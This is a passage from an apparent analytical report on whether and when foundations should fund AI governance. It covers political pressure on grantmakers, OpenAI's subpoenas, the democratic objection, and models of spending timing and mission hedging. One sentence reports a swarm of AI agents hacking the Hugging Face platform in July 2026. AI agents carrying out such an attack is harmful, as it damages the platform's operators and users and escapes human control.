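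The threats became more direct in September 2025, after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Vice President JD Vance accused Ford and Open Society Foundations of funding a magazine that he said had justified the killing, and complained about their generous tax treatment. Later that month Trump signed a memorandum directing federal agencies to investigate the funders of political violence, including nonprofits. Advocates feared that officials would apply it to ordinary critics of the government.

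Congress has also investigated nonprofits, mainly over foreign influence. In July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed three left-wing groups over more than $39 million tied to the businessman Neville Singham (Nomani and Dorgan 2026, *House panel subpoenas 3 left-wing groups in probe of $39M*). None of the three is known for work on AI, but in September another House panel planned a hearing on alleged foreign influence that would cover campaigns against American AI and data centers (Nomani 2026, *House panel to probe foreign ‘Trojan horses’ as Singham scrutiny widens*). A foundation that funds critics of data centers could reasonably see this as a warning.

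*Silenced, Sidelined and Under Threat* (2026), by the Democrats on the Committee on House Administration, accuses the administration of turning the IRS against nonprofits it dislikes, and says that baseless congressional investigations use up nonprofits' limited resources. This is one party's account of the other. Republicans will lose control of the House committees in January 2027, but the IRS and the Justice Department will still answer to the president.

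### OpenAI's subpoenas

An AI company has also put pressure on grantees. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk over its plan to restructure, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the San Francisco Foundation, itself a grantmaker.

Another was Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law. In August, while the legislature was still debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at dinnertime. Calvin said OpenAI had asked for all his private communications about SB 53 and was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). The head of the Midas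 Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said the company had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with the company's commercial rivals. Kwon called subpoenas a standard way to gather information in litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only commented on harmonising it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

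Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so there was some reason to ask about its funding. A request for messages about a state bill, as Calvin describes it, is harder to connect to the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great". Encode said it had no funding from Musk, and it refused to hand over any documents. OpenAI had not responded by October.

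### Has the pressure changed what foundations fund?

Nearly all the evidence is testimony, and it is mixed. For *Evolving Foundation Responses to a Sector in Crisis* (2026), the Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed about 180 foundation chief executives in May 2026. Of these, 48% said their foundation had increased its engagement in policy or advocacy since the federal government's actions of early 2025, but 53% named some form of risk aversion as a barrier to their response. The survey was not about AI, and the two groups may overlap.

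Humanity AI, the largest joint AI pledge by established foundations, came after the threats had begun. Ford helped launch it about a month after Vance attacked Ford by name, and in 2026 the pooled fund supported advocacy with federal regulators. The pressure did not stop these members from joining, but it may have affected what they were willing to fund or deterred other foundations. Open Society Foundations took part in the 2023 pledge but not in Humanity AI, and it is unknown whether the threats influenced this.

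OpenAI's subpoenas do not seem to have silenced their main targets either. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his career but went on to criticise the company in public. PICO California, part of a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, accepted $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation and said it would stay active in the coalition (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2026, *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*). The grant carried only the usual restrictions on advocacy by charities.

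No one appears to have counted the AI governance grants that foundations cut, delayed or reworded because of political pressure. Grant databases could not supply a count, because they list only the grants that went ahead. A researcher would have to ask program officers which proposals they had dropped, and why.

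## Should AI be a central cause for foundations?

By 2026, few people in philanthropy still argued that foundations should ignore AI. When a Jewish Funders Network panel warned Jewish philanthropy against sitting out the conversation, two donors, Kanfer and Kanfer Stewart (2026), agreed in *If we're going to fund AI, let's fund it right* and turned to what funders should pay for. Calls to make AI "central" are harder to judge because the word can mean three things. A foundation can give AI its own program, ask every existing program how AI affects its work, or spend more on AI than on anything else. Most arguments for AI as a cause support one or two of these but not all three.

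### A program, a question or a budget

Several members of Humanity AI have had their own technology programs. MacArthur has one, and Ford had one called Technology and Society. Ford Foundation's *U.S. and International Strategy* noted that few other private foundations concentrated on how technology and society affect each other. A dedicated program solves the problem of AI falling between subject areas, because it makes AI someone's job.

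A program can also disappear. In October 2026, a year after it helped launch Humanity AI, Ford announced a new strategy. *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015* (Lake, 2026) lists seven new funding areas: racial justice, gender equality, the economy, public information, safety, international cooperation and democratic government. None has AI or technology in its name. Ford will publish the detailed strategies during 2027, so AI may well return under information or the economy, but it would have to compete with other subjects in those areas for a share of the roughly $700 million Ford expects to grant that year.

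Ford's president, Heather Gerken, told Pollard (2026) in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers* that without the rule of law and a working election system, all of Ford's other values and projects "fall apart". People who want AI to be central often make the same argument about AI, but a foundation can't treat two different subjects as the one on which all its other work depends.

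Porticus and Laudes Foundation chose the second meaning when they asked for an analysis of how AI influences their grantmaking programs. The Kauffman Foundation and Ford have set up AI fellowships partly to inform grantmaking strategy, according to Forster and Iyer. In 2026, Coefficient Giving also offered a total of $10 million to $30 million for projects that would improve health and incomes in a world that AI may transform, with grants from under $100,000 to $10 million, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). Asking how AI affects a foundation's programs is the cheapest way to make AI central. It takes some staff time and perhaps a consultant, and it may lead to no AI grants.

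Coefficient is also the best example of the third meaning. Its catastrophic-risk teams expect to give around $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. That is about half of the $2 billion Coefficient is on track to give this year, according to Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The $1 billion covers engineered pandemics as well as AI, and much of the AI money pays for technical research. In 2025 Coefficient's AI governance team gave a little over $140 million, about 14% of the organisation's total, so even at Coefficient, AI governance alone is not the largest part of the budget.

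Making AI a central cause in the third sense would be a huge change for an established foundation. Split equally, Humanity AI's pledge is $10 million a year per member, about 1.4% of what Ford expects to give in 2027.

### Does AI undermine the programs foundations already run?

Forster and Iyer start from the theory of change, the assumptions every program makes about how its grants lead to results. AI is changing the conditions that made those assumptions true, in fields from employment to healthcare. A foundation that doesn't check its assumptions may keep funding work that no longer helps anyone, so every program should review its strategy.

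Job training is their clearest case. Suppose a foundation pays for a one-year bookkeeping course for people on low incomes.

| What the foundation assumes | How AI could change it |
| --- | --- |
| The course teaches skills that employers need | Software does much of the routine bookkeeping |
| Graduates find entry-level jobs | Firms hire fewer beginners and give more work to experienced staff who use AI |
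| The first job leads to a better one | With fewer junior posts, people have no way to gain experience |
| Higher pay follows | Employers keep most of the gains from higher productivity |

At $5,000 per person, the course costs the foundation $1 million for 200 people. If 120 graduates find work, the foundation has spent about $8,300 per job. If AI halves that number to 60, the cost rises to about $16,700 per job, even though the teaching is as good as before. A foundation that counts certificates instead of jobs wouldn't notice the increase.

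How likely this is depends on the labor market. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In the Face-Off Against AI, Funders Need to Have Workers’ Backs* (2025), Mike Kubzansky, then head of Omidyar Network, and Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation note that unemployment among recent American college graduates had risen above the national average. They blame this partly on employers using AI instead of hiring beginners. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs by 2030. The article is an opinion piece, and graduates can struggle for other reasons, such as a general slowdown in hiring. Still, a program officer who is unsure whether bookkeeping jobs will vanish can think the question worth investigating.

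Forster and Iyer's other cases are less clear-cut. Clinical software that helps decide who receives care and when could widen health inequalities or catch diseases earlier. Teenagers who turn to a chatbot for emotional support may drift away from people who could help them, or the chatbot could direct them to a counsellor sooner. In both fields, AI could make a program's existing grants more or less effective, which is a reason to review the program but not a sufficient basis for deciding what to fund.

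One worry is that foundations follow fashions. Their funding for democracy tripled between 2016 and 2020, dipped in 2021 and has climbed only slightly since, according to Candid figures that Pollard cites. Sanjiv Rao of the Democracy Fund complains of a "boom and bust cycle" tied to election years. Groups hire in the good years and lay people off afterwards. Interest in technology and society has also risen and fallen twice, after 2017 and after 2020. If every program officer now has to show an interest in AI, applicants will learn to mention it in their proposals, and some may take on AI projects they don't want, such as a chatbot for a youth charity.

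The objection is stronger against new spending than against a review. A foundation can study its programs without committing money, and a program officer for land conservation should be free to report that AI changes very little there. Forster and Iyer also recommend revisiting the question regularly, and a foundation that does so is not just following a fashion.

So their argument supports asking every program about AI, but it gives much less support to AI governance in particular. A foundation that finds its bookkeeping course out of date can teach a different subject, add lessons on AI tools, or back rules on how employers introduce AI, and only the last is governance. In Australia, the Paul Ramsay Foundation worried that AI could worsen inequality if market forces alone determined its use. In *PRF seeking experienced consultant for a request for services*, it then asked for advice on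 a fund that would help disadvantaged communities benefit from data and AI, which sounds closer to adoption than to governance.

### Scale, neglect and tractability

Effective altruists compare causes by asking how large a problem is, how few resources it gets, and how much progress more resources would bring. They often write this as a product:

good per extra dollar = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem solved by 1% more resources) × (% more resources from one extra dollar)

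The three terms are scale, tractability and neglect. The case for AI is that the scale is enormous, the problem is highly neglected because few donors are interested, and tractability is at least not close to zero. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, described the original reasoning to Smith as "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

Neglect is the easiest term in the formula to check, and it has been shrinking. Adding $1 million to the $566 million that the funders in Manifund's bulletin gave in 2025 would have raised the total by about 0.18%, but adding it to the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 would raise the total by only 0.05%. Unless the danger has grown or money has become more useful, an extra dollar now does less than a third as much good as it did a year ago. Much of the increase went to technical research, so governance may still be more neglected than the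 totals suggest. The formula also implies that donors should keep comparing causes. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that the organisation tries to move money between causes until the last dollar does about the same good in each.

Tractability is the hardest term to estimate. Berger's letter offers MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, as an example of what early money can do. Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and the first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. (The letter discloses that Berger's wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.) Another grantee, Redwood Research, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. It was one of two groups OpenAI called on when a swarm of AI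 agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

These examples show that money can create experts and organisations that didn't exist before, but not how much safer anyone is as a result, which we need to know to apply the formula. Berger was also doubtful at first, and writes that the risks seemed less important and less tractable than colleagues believed. Rapid progress in AI changed Berger's mind, but that progress is evidence about the size of the problem more than about whether grants can solve it.

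People are dying of causes that charities know how to prevent. Suppose it costs $5,000 to save a life, which is within the range GiveWell has published for its best charities. Then $10 million, one member's equal share of Humanity AI for a year, could save 2,000 lives. Supporters of AI grants have to claim, on far weaker evidence, that the work will do more good than that.

Coefficient has responded partly by spending more on both. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion this year, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Few foundations have donors who can do this, though, and Coefficient admits that it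 still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions". The forum post also reports that Coefficient has halved the cost-effectiveness it requires of a health grant. Moving a dollar from health to AI therefore still means giving up some health benefit, but less than before.

The objection applies less to Mellon or Ford, which would probably not have spent their AI money on malaria. For them the alternative might be a museum, a voting rights group or a job training course. Berger says Coefficient doesn't spend more on American democracy, because the subject is less neglected than others, while Ford is making democracy its main purpose. Their choices differ because Ford is a social justice foundation and isn't trying to rank every cause in the world, not because either has miscalculated.

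The argument from scale, neglect and tractability is the only one of the four that could justify giving AI the largest share of a budget. It does so for a donor who is willing to compare all causes and act on very uncertain estimates. Most foundations have a mission that rules out such a broad comparison. They could still use the same three criteria within a program, for instance to choose a neglected question about AI and employment over one that a dozen think tanks already study.

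### Are early rules hard to reverse?

John Palfrey, the president of the MacArthur Foundation, writes in *Future Problem-Solving* (2025) that American policymakers missed the chance to protect the internet from misuse when it became commercial in the 1990s, and that three decades of inaction followed. He sees a similar "window of opportunity" for AI. Governments are choosing their first rules now, and those rules will become harder to change once companies, courts and customers have organised themselves around them. If so, a dollar spent on governance today has more influence than one spent after the rules have settled.

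The history of the internet gives this argument some support. Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post, lasted for decades despite critics in both parties. But Palfrey also names President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI as one of the building blocks already in place, though President Trump had revoked it in January 2025, months before the essay appeared. Statutes, technical standards and agencies with their own staff are harder to remove than executive orders, which any president can revoke, so the argument works best for grants that help create them.

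Kubzansky and Howard describe one such grant. With money from Omidyar Network and Ford, a nonprofit called the Model Alliance helped pass New York's Fashion Workers Act, which gives models control over digital replicas of themselves. The two writers call the act the first American law on generative AI in the workplace. Repealing it would require the legislature to pass a new bill.

But bad rules can last as long as good ones, and nobody is sure which AI rules are good. Coefficient, after more than ten years in the field, says it has no single theory of change for making AI go well. In an essay for an anthology on the AI arms race, Palfrey writes that philanthropy "values prudence over speed" and that meaningful change rarely comes from rapid, reactive measures. That caution is hard to reconcile with a chance to shape AI rules that may soon pass.

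Coefficient's answer is to support a range of work that seems useful across many possible futures. Training people to test AI models is a good example, since a regulator will need them whether the rules turn out strict or loose. This approach makes sense for research and expertise, but it is less helpful to a foundation deciding whether to support a campaign for a particular standard, where waiting and acting can both be mistakes.

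This argument mainly supports a program of its own. To tell a rule that will last from one that won't, and to notice when a legislature is about to decide, a foundation needs staff who follow the subject all year. A review every few years would miss most of it. (Whether a closing window also justifies drawing down an endowment is a question about the timing of spending.)

### Can foundations counter the power of AI companies?

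In Palfrey's account, the companies that build AI and a patchwork of governments shape the technology. The companies pursue their business interests. Governments often lack the technical skill to influence AI, and the few that matter most are rich and powerful. Charities in education, health or justice lack the remit and resources to take part. Foundations' money depends on neither companies nor voters, so they can fund groups that are now left out.

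Humanity AI's founders want their pledge to combat the disproportionate influence of wealthy AI developers, according to MarketBeat's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million*. Digital Watch's *Humanity AI launches $500M initiative to build a people-centred future* adds that they don't want to leave decisions to a few technology firms. Kubzansky and Howard say funders frame AI as a technological issue when it is really about power. They apply the same idea to work, arguing that paying to retrain displaced workers is not enough if those workers have no say in how employers use AI.

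The article's evidence for the imbalance is a poll by Omidyar Network, in which only 39% of unionised workers and 34% of other workers believed they could control the future of digital technology in their workplace. The small gap is awkward for the article's recommendation to organise workers, since belonging to a union seems to make people only slightly more confident. However, the poll measures what workers believe, not what unions achieve.

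Foundation money is not the only counterweight. Hollywood's writers won limits on studios' use of AI by striking in 2023, and local votes have stopped data centers. Several governments run AI safety institutes, although Berger says these have struggled to keep staff. A weaker but more convincing argument for foundation funding is that only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and someone has to pay for the policy research, testing and legal work that unorganised people need and can't buy.

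Foundations also have far less money than the technology industry. Palfrey concedes in the anthology essay that a foundation "could exhaust all its resources in a year and still fall short". MacArthur's endowment of $9.2 billion would not cover a year of the largest technology companies' spending on AI. Palfrey proposes that funders work together. In February 2025, MacArthur and other philanthropies joined governments and technology firms in Paris to launch Current AI, a $400 million public-interest foundation. Pooling raises more money, but if the partners include technology firms, the resulting fund is not independent of the industry.

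The Fashion Workers Act is a better reply. The Model Alliance didn't need to outspend anybody, because it sought one law in one state on a subject where most companies had little at stake. Foundations can expect more trouble where a rule would cost the largest developers a lot of money, because those companies will lobby hard and tax law keeps foundations from funding the same kind of lobbying.

This reasoning supports both a dedicated program and the question put to every program. A dedicated program can fund the specialists needed to test a frontier model or draft a liability law, while a labor program already funds people who know warehouses well enough to bargain over surveillance in them. Kubzansky and Howard want AI to become part of existing work on labor rights, equity and economic justice, and they name Omidyar Network, Irvine, Ford and the Freedom Together Foundation among the funders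 that have begun doing this. Independence doesn't require any foundation to give AI the largest share of its budget.

### The objection from democracy

All four arguments assume that it is good for foundations to influence how a country governs AI. Some people reject this because they object to a rich person's foundation helping to decide public policy at all, more than to any particular grant.

Rob Reich argues that a foundation turns private wealth into public power, with a subsidy from people who have no say in how it is used, though he goes on to defend foundations in the same Boston Review essay. A foundation has no customers or voters to answer to. It also hears little criticism, because the people who know its work best are its grantees, who have good reason not to offend their funder. The law requires little disclosure beyond an annual tax return, and the donor's wishes can bind the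 foundation long after the donor's death. The public helps to pay, because a top-rate taxpayer who gives $100 to a foundation can save around $35 in income tax.

People on the right make a similar complaint. As a Senate candidate in 2021, JD Vance called Ford and other foundations "cancers on American society" and objected to taxpayers subsidising them. In *Future Problem-Solving*, Palfrey accepts part of the criticism, saying that some philanthropy has done more harm than good by reinforcing unjust imbalances of power, and that the tax break makes sense only if foundations invest patiently in long-term change. Otherwise it would be more efficient to tax the money and spend it on current needs.

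The Horizon fellowships illustrate the objection. The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find government jobs. In 2023, Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying through Horizon for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some were already involved in negotiations over how Congress would regulate AI. Bordelon also linked the fellows to a network that pressed Washington to focus on long-term risks. Critics feared this would distract Congress from more immediate rules restricting technology companies.

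Horizon itself says it wants to bridge the gap between policy and new technology, after lawmakers struggled for years to keep up with social media and the gig economy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. Fellows spend one or two years in places such as Senate offices, the Defense Department or the Brookings Institution. Most have a background in AI or biotechnology. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favorable assessment written for donors, notes that every fellow who had finished the program had stayed in policy or public service. Supporters will count that as a success, but Bordelon's critics could see it as influence that outlasts the grant.

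A defender can add that no office has to accept a fellow and that elected members still decide how to vote. Both points are fair, but they don't fully answer the complaint, because a funder doesn't need to tell fellows what to write if the program attracts people who already share the funder's concerns. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that some fellows had worked on policies affecting effective altruists' goals. Many effective altruists, for example, support limits on exports of advanced chips to China. This shows an overlap of interests, which is weaker than evidence that a donor changed a law.

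Congress would still have faced outside influence without Open Philanthropy's money. The American Association for the Advancement of Science ran its own group of congressional AI fellows with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, according to a news report quoted on belfry.rip. Congress might want to regulate these companies. It closed its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. If it paid for more experts itself, it would have less need for fellows from either source.

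Seeking influence with insiders may also affect what a funder chooses not to fund. A reader in the forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* relayed activist Holly Elmore's claim that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause in AI development because these could reduce their influence with AI companies. The claim is second-hand, and a funder might turn down such campaigns for other reasons, but it describes a real drawback of working from the inside.

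Berger gave Smith a more general defence of foundation power, which is that philanthropy's natural role is to support causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority of voters and no paying market. Global health fits this well, since the people who benefit live abroad and can't vote in American elections. AI governance fits it less well than it used to. The announcement of Humanity AI's first grants on the Ford Foundation's website cites growing public concern about AI, and a majority of voters in the 2026 exit poll called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. Foundations can now say they are helping the public get what it wants, but they then have to show that their grantees want the same things, and a voter angry about electricity bills may care very little about engineered pandemics.

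Palfrey offers another answer, pluralism. Donors hold many different views, so no single one can dictate policy. That is plausible for the arts or education. For catastrophic risks from AI it is weak, because Coefficient accounted for 72% of the money in Manifund's list for 2025, and most of Coefficient's money has come from one couple. Coefficient has acknowledged the general danger. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says that it wants health and wellbeing work to depend less on any single funder, partly to reduce groupthink. AI has far fewer large funders than global health does, so the point applies there with more force. (Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies raise a further problem, conflicts of interest.)

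The democratic objection is partly a reason for more foundations to enter the field. Ten funders with modest programs and different politics would give lawmakers a wider choice of experts than one funder whose largest cause is AI. The objection hardly applies to a review of existing programs, since a review gives a foundation no new power.

Grants also differ in how they distribute influence. In a letter quoted by Weiss, Palfrey argued that people affected by AI systems should have a say in how those systems are introduced. Humanity AI's open call sought projects in which workers, artists, students or teachers set the goals. Such grants spread influence more widely, although the foundation still chooses which communities get the money. A grant that places fellows in a legislator's office concentrates influence, and the foundation owes the public more information about who the fellows are,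 where they work, who selected them and who paid.

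## Should foundations spend on AI governance now or later?

A foundation that wants to fund AI governance can keep its money invested and make bigger grants in a few years. Waiting does more good only if the investments grow faster than grants become less effective. That seems unlikely for an ordinary endowment if the work depends on new organisations, which take years to build. It is more plausible for research on questions that will still be open in 2030.

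### A formula for waiting

Suppose a foundation's investments return r a year, and the good that one dollar does falls by a fraction d each year. After t years a dollar has grown to (1+r)^t dollars, and each of those does (1−d)^t times as much good as a dollar given today. The value of waiting, compared with giving now, is therefore

(1 + r)^t × (1 − d)^t

Waiting a year achieves more than spending now if (1+r)(1−d) is more than 1, where r is the endowment's annual return and d is the fraction by which the impact of a grant dollar falls each year. At a return of 7%, close to what Kresge's endowment earned over the past decade, the break-even d is 1 − 1/1.07, or about 6.5%.

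| Yearly fall in the good a dollar does (d) | Value of waiting 3 years | Value of waiting 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −5% (grants get better) | 1.42 | 3.20 |
| 3% | 1.12 | 1.45 |
| 6.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.06 |

If d is 15%, a foundation that holds back $10 million for three years will have about $12.3 million to give, but the money will do only as much good as $7.5 million would today.

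The economist Philip Trammell calls d the "charitable discount rate". In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018), he writes that for a donor who doesn't expect to learn anything by waiting, the choice depends roughly on whether the interest rate is higher than d. But he thinks donors will learn a lot by waiting, and that this matters more than everything else.

Several things could make d large for AI governance. Rules may become harder to change, so a grant in 2030 would have less influence than one in 2027. New donors may fund the best opportunities first. The growth in AI safety funding expected between 2025 and 2026 implies a d of about 69% for that year, using the formula for scale, tractability and neglect. The figure for governance is probably lower, but it could easily exceed 6.5%.

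Learning could also make d negative. In 2015 a foundation had to guess which harms AI would cause and which laws legislators might pass. By 2026 it could read incident reports and compare state laws already in force, and a funder who waits until 2030 will know even more.

How quickly a grant loses value with delay varies across the field. Money to comment on a draft regulation is worthless once the deadline has passed, while a study of who is liable for an AI system's mistakes may be just as useful two years later. A foundation could sensibly pay for the comment now and leave the study for later.

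### The case for patience

Trammell's argument, known as patient philanthropy, concerns much longer periods than three years. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), introducing an interview with Trammell for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, give the example of $1,000 invested at 5% a year, which would grow to about $125,000 after a century and $17 million after two. American shares have returned more than 7% a year over the past hundred years, which roughly doubles the money every decade and multiplies it about a thousandfold in a century. A reason to give now has to outweigh that growth.

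Trammell adds two other reasons to wait. Later donors know more. Two hundred years ago, for example, nobody could have chosen to fund bed nets against malaria, because nobody knew about germs. It would also be a coincidence if the present were the moment when money could do the most good.

One objection is that a fund may not survive for centuries, or that its trustees may forget what it was for. Trammell treats these risks as another yearly loss, so a 1% annual chance of losing everything has the same effect as adding one percentage point to d. Trammell mentions the waqfs, charitable trusts under Islamic law, as a precedent. They came to own perhaps 10% to 30% of the economy in places such as Egypt and the Ottoman Empire, and many carried out their missions for a very long time before governments seized them.

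Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that recipients can invest too. If a donor gives money to poor people today, they can buy the same index fund the donor would have bought and earn the same 7%. The same reasoning applies to AI governance. A foundation could endow a testing laboratory now and let it decide when to spend the money, which would also protect the laboratory if the funder changed strategy.

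At the start of the Covid pandemic, Trammell argued that patient donors should not rush to spend on it, because most of the damage would come within a few years, and governments and less patient donors would pay for the response. Patient donors should instead save for crises with unusually long-lasting effects. AI governance is the kind of problem those savings are meant for if early AI rules last for decades, or if AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

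Trammell largely accepted this in the interview. For people who expect transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) within a decade or so, there is "a very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". If it is further off, whether to spend now or later becomes unclear again. Trammell also said that a high risk of extinction does not by itself justify haste. If donors can do nothing about a 1% yearly risk, it only adds a percentage point to d. If grants can reduce the risk, it becomes a strong reason to spend now. The argument about timing therefore depends on how much grants can reduce the risk, which is the hardest thing to estimate in the case for funding AI governance.

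A patient funder should also consider what other funders are doing. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, studies how donors who fund the same public good but differ in patience affect each other's spending schedules. If impatient donors are already covering the early years, a patient one can save for later. An established foundation might reason that Coefficient Giving is spending quickly enough for everybody. That would make sense for model testing, which Coefficient funds heavily, but not for workers' rights or automated benefits systems, much of which Coefficient's governance call excluded.

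### How fast should a funder spend if powerful AI is near?

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. In the model, one funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and can spend it on research or on influence over how companies and governments develop AI. Both have diminishing returns, and unspent money earns interest. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. As preparedness increases, the chance of a good outcome rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off.

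The best spending rate in the model depends mostly on when AGI is likely to arrive. It is about 35% of the funder's capital per year with a median arrival date of 2030 and a hard safety problem, and about 12% with a median of 2040 and a problem of medium difficulty. Even the slowest schedules require spending at least 5% a year, while the funders Cook and Corlouer had in mind were spending at most 3%.

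Spending on influence also falls more sharply over time than spending on research, probably because influence gets more expensive as AI becomes important and more people compete to shape it. Influence includes getting policies passed, so this suggests governance grants should come earlier than research grants.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a model with a much lower best spending rate, which stays at or below 5% a year even if AGI is expected soon. The essay also says its model is not correct, and Cook and Corlouer urge readers to enter their own numbers. A board therefore shouldn't take an exact payout from either model. Both models favour faster spending when timelines are shorter, but they differ on how much faster.

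Many people in the field now expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking says transformative AI may arrive within the next few years and gives this as a main reason for spending more. Rob Reich, the critic of foundations, gives a different reason in *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 discussion in Asterisk. He argues that if AI brings material abundance in 10 or 20 years, fewer causes will need charity afterwards, so donors who believe the AI companies' forecasts should spend much more each year before then.

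### Should donors wait for the intelligence explosion?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from short timelines. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson, suggests that donors should do most of their giving during the explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI itself, and not before it. They think donors who invest for that period could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times. AI workers could also replace human staff by then, so charities would no longer have to spend months hiring.

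A tenfold return would make waiting worthwhile unless each dollar had lost 90% of its value by then. MacAskill and Davidson present this as early research and list several weaknesses. New donors may crowd out the money, donors' values may drift, and good philanthropy may depend on real-world lessons that AI cannot speed up. They also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill's draft estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of the current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund would give 30% to 50%. Its main argument is that most other donors already own AI shares too, so their budgets would also grow if those shares rose. For example, a donor with $1 billion to give this year might supply half of all the funding. If that donor waited for the shares to rise tenfold,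 the $10 billion would join a trillion dollars a year from other people whose shares had risen just as much, and would make up only about 1% of the total.

Share of funding is a crude measure, because a trillion dollars would accomplish more in total than two billion. But Manifund is right that a return everyone receives gives nobody an advantage. Its second argument is that organisations need time to find out what works and earn trust, so grants now create better opportunities later. MacAskill agrees that such grants are often the best. Manifund also proposes spending on elections, which private foundations can't do.

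An established foundation has less to gain from waiting than the donors MacAskill has in mind. New money from AI fortunes would make its grants a smaller share of total funding, as it would theirs, but a diversified endowment is unlikely to grow tenfold.

### Investing in AI companies as a hedge

A foundation could respond by buying more AI shares. This would be a form of mission hedging, which means holding investments that gain value when the problem a donor cares about gets worse, so that the donor has more money when it is most needed. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* gives a climate change example in which an ordinary investor puts 10% of a portfolio into an oil company's shares and a donor who wants to hedge puts in 19%.

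A hypothetical foundation has $10 million to invest and sees two equally likely futures. AI shares triple if AI advances fast and halve if it stalls. The foundation could instead buy a diversified fund that grows by 75% in both cases, which is the same average return as AI shares.

| Value of a governance dollar | $10 million in AI shares | $10 million in the diversified fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
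| 2 if AI advances fast, 1 if it stalls | 32.5 | 26.25 |
| 1 if AI advances fast, 2 if it stalls | 20 | 26.25 |

The cells show the average good done, in millions of units. Hedging does 24% more good in the first row and 24% less in the second. The second row could well be the true one. If AI advances fast, the field will fill up with donors who made money from AI, and there may be too little time to build anything. A dollar spent on governance could then do less good than in a slower world.

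*A generalized strategy of mission hedging* names AI safety as one of the two most promising uses of mission hedging, but warns that hedging ties a donor financially to one cause. *Philanthropists probably shouldn’t mission hedge AI progress* tests a range of assumptions and finds that the hedge usually looks worse than the best ordinary portfolio.

The other drawback is concentration. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff had a chance to sell some of their shares, but so many kept them that buyers couldn't get as many shares as they wanted. *Most donors get risk wrong* says the bet paid off handsomely but calls it extremely risky. A foundation with a large stake in AI companies would also profit from firms that its grantees may want to restrain.

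When a foundation's hedge gains value, the payout rule requires the foundation to give more. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, held 68.5 million of the chipmaker's shares at the end of 2023. The share price then rose by nearly 200% in 2024, and Fortune's *Nvidia’s stock surge means CEO’s foundation must double giving* (2024) reported that the foundation's required giving was likely to jump again the next year. But the money can go to any charitable cause, so the rule doesn't guarantee that any of it will fund AI governance.

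### Can the field use more money?

Spending sooner helps only if somebody can use the money well. A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can spend well with its existing people and organisations.

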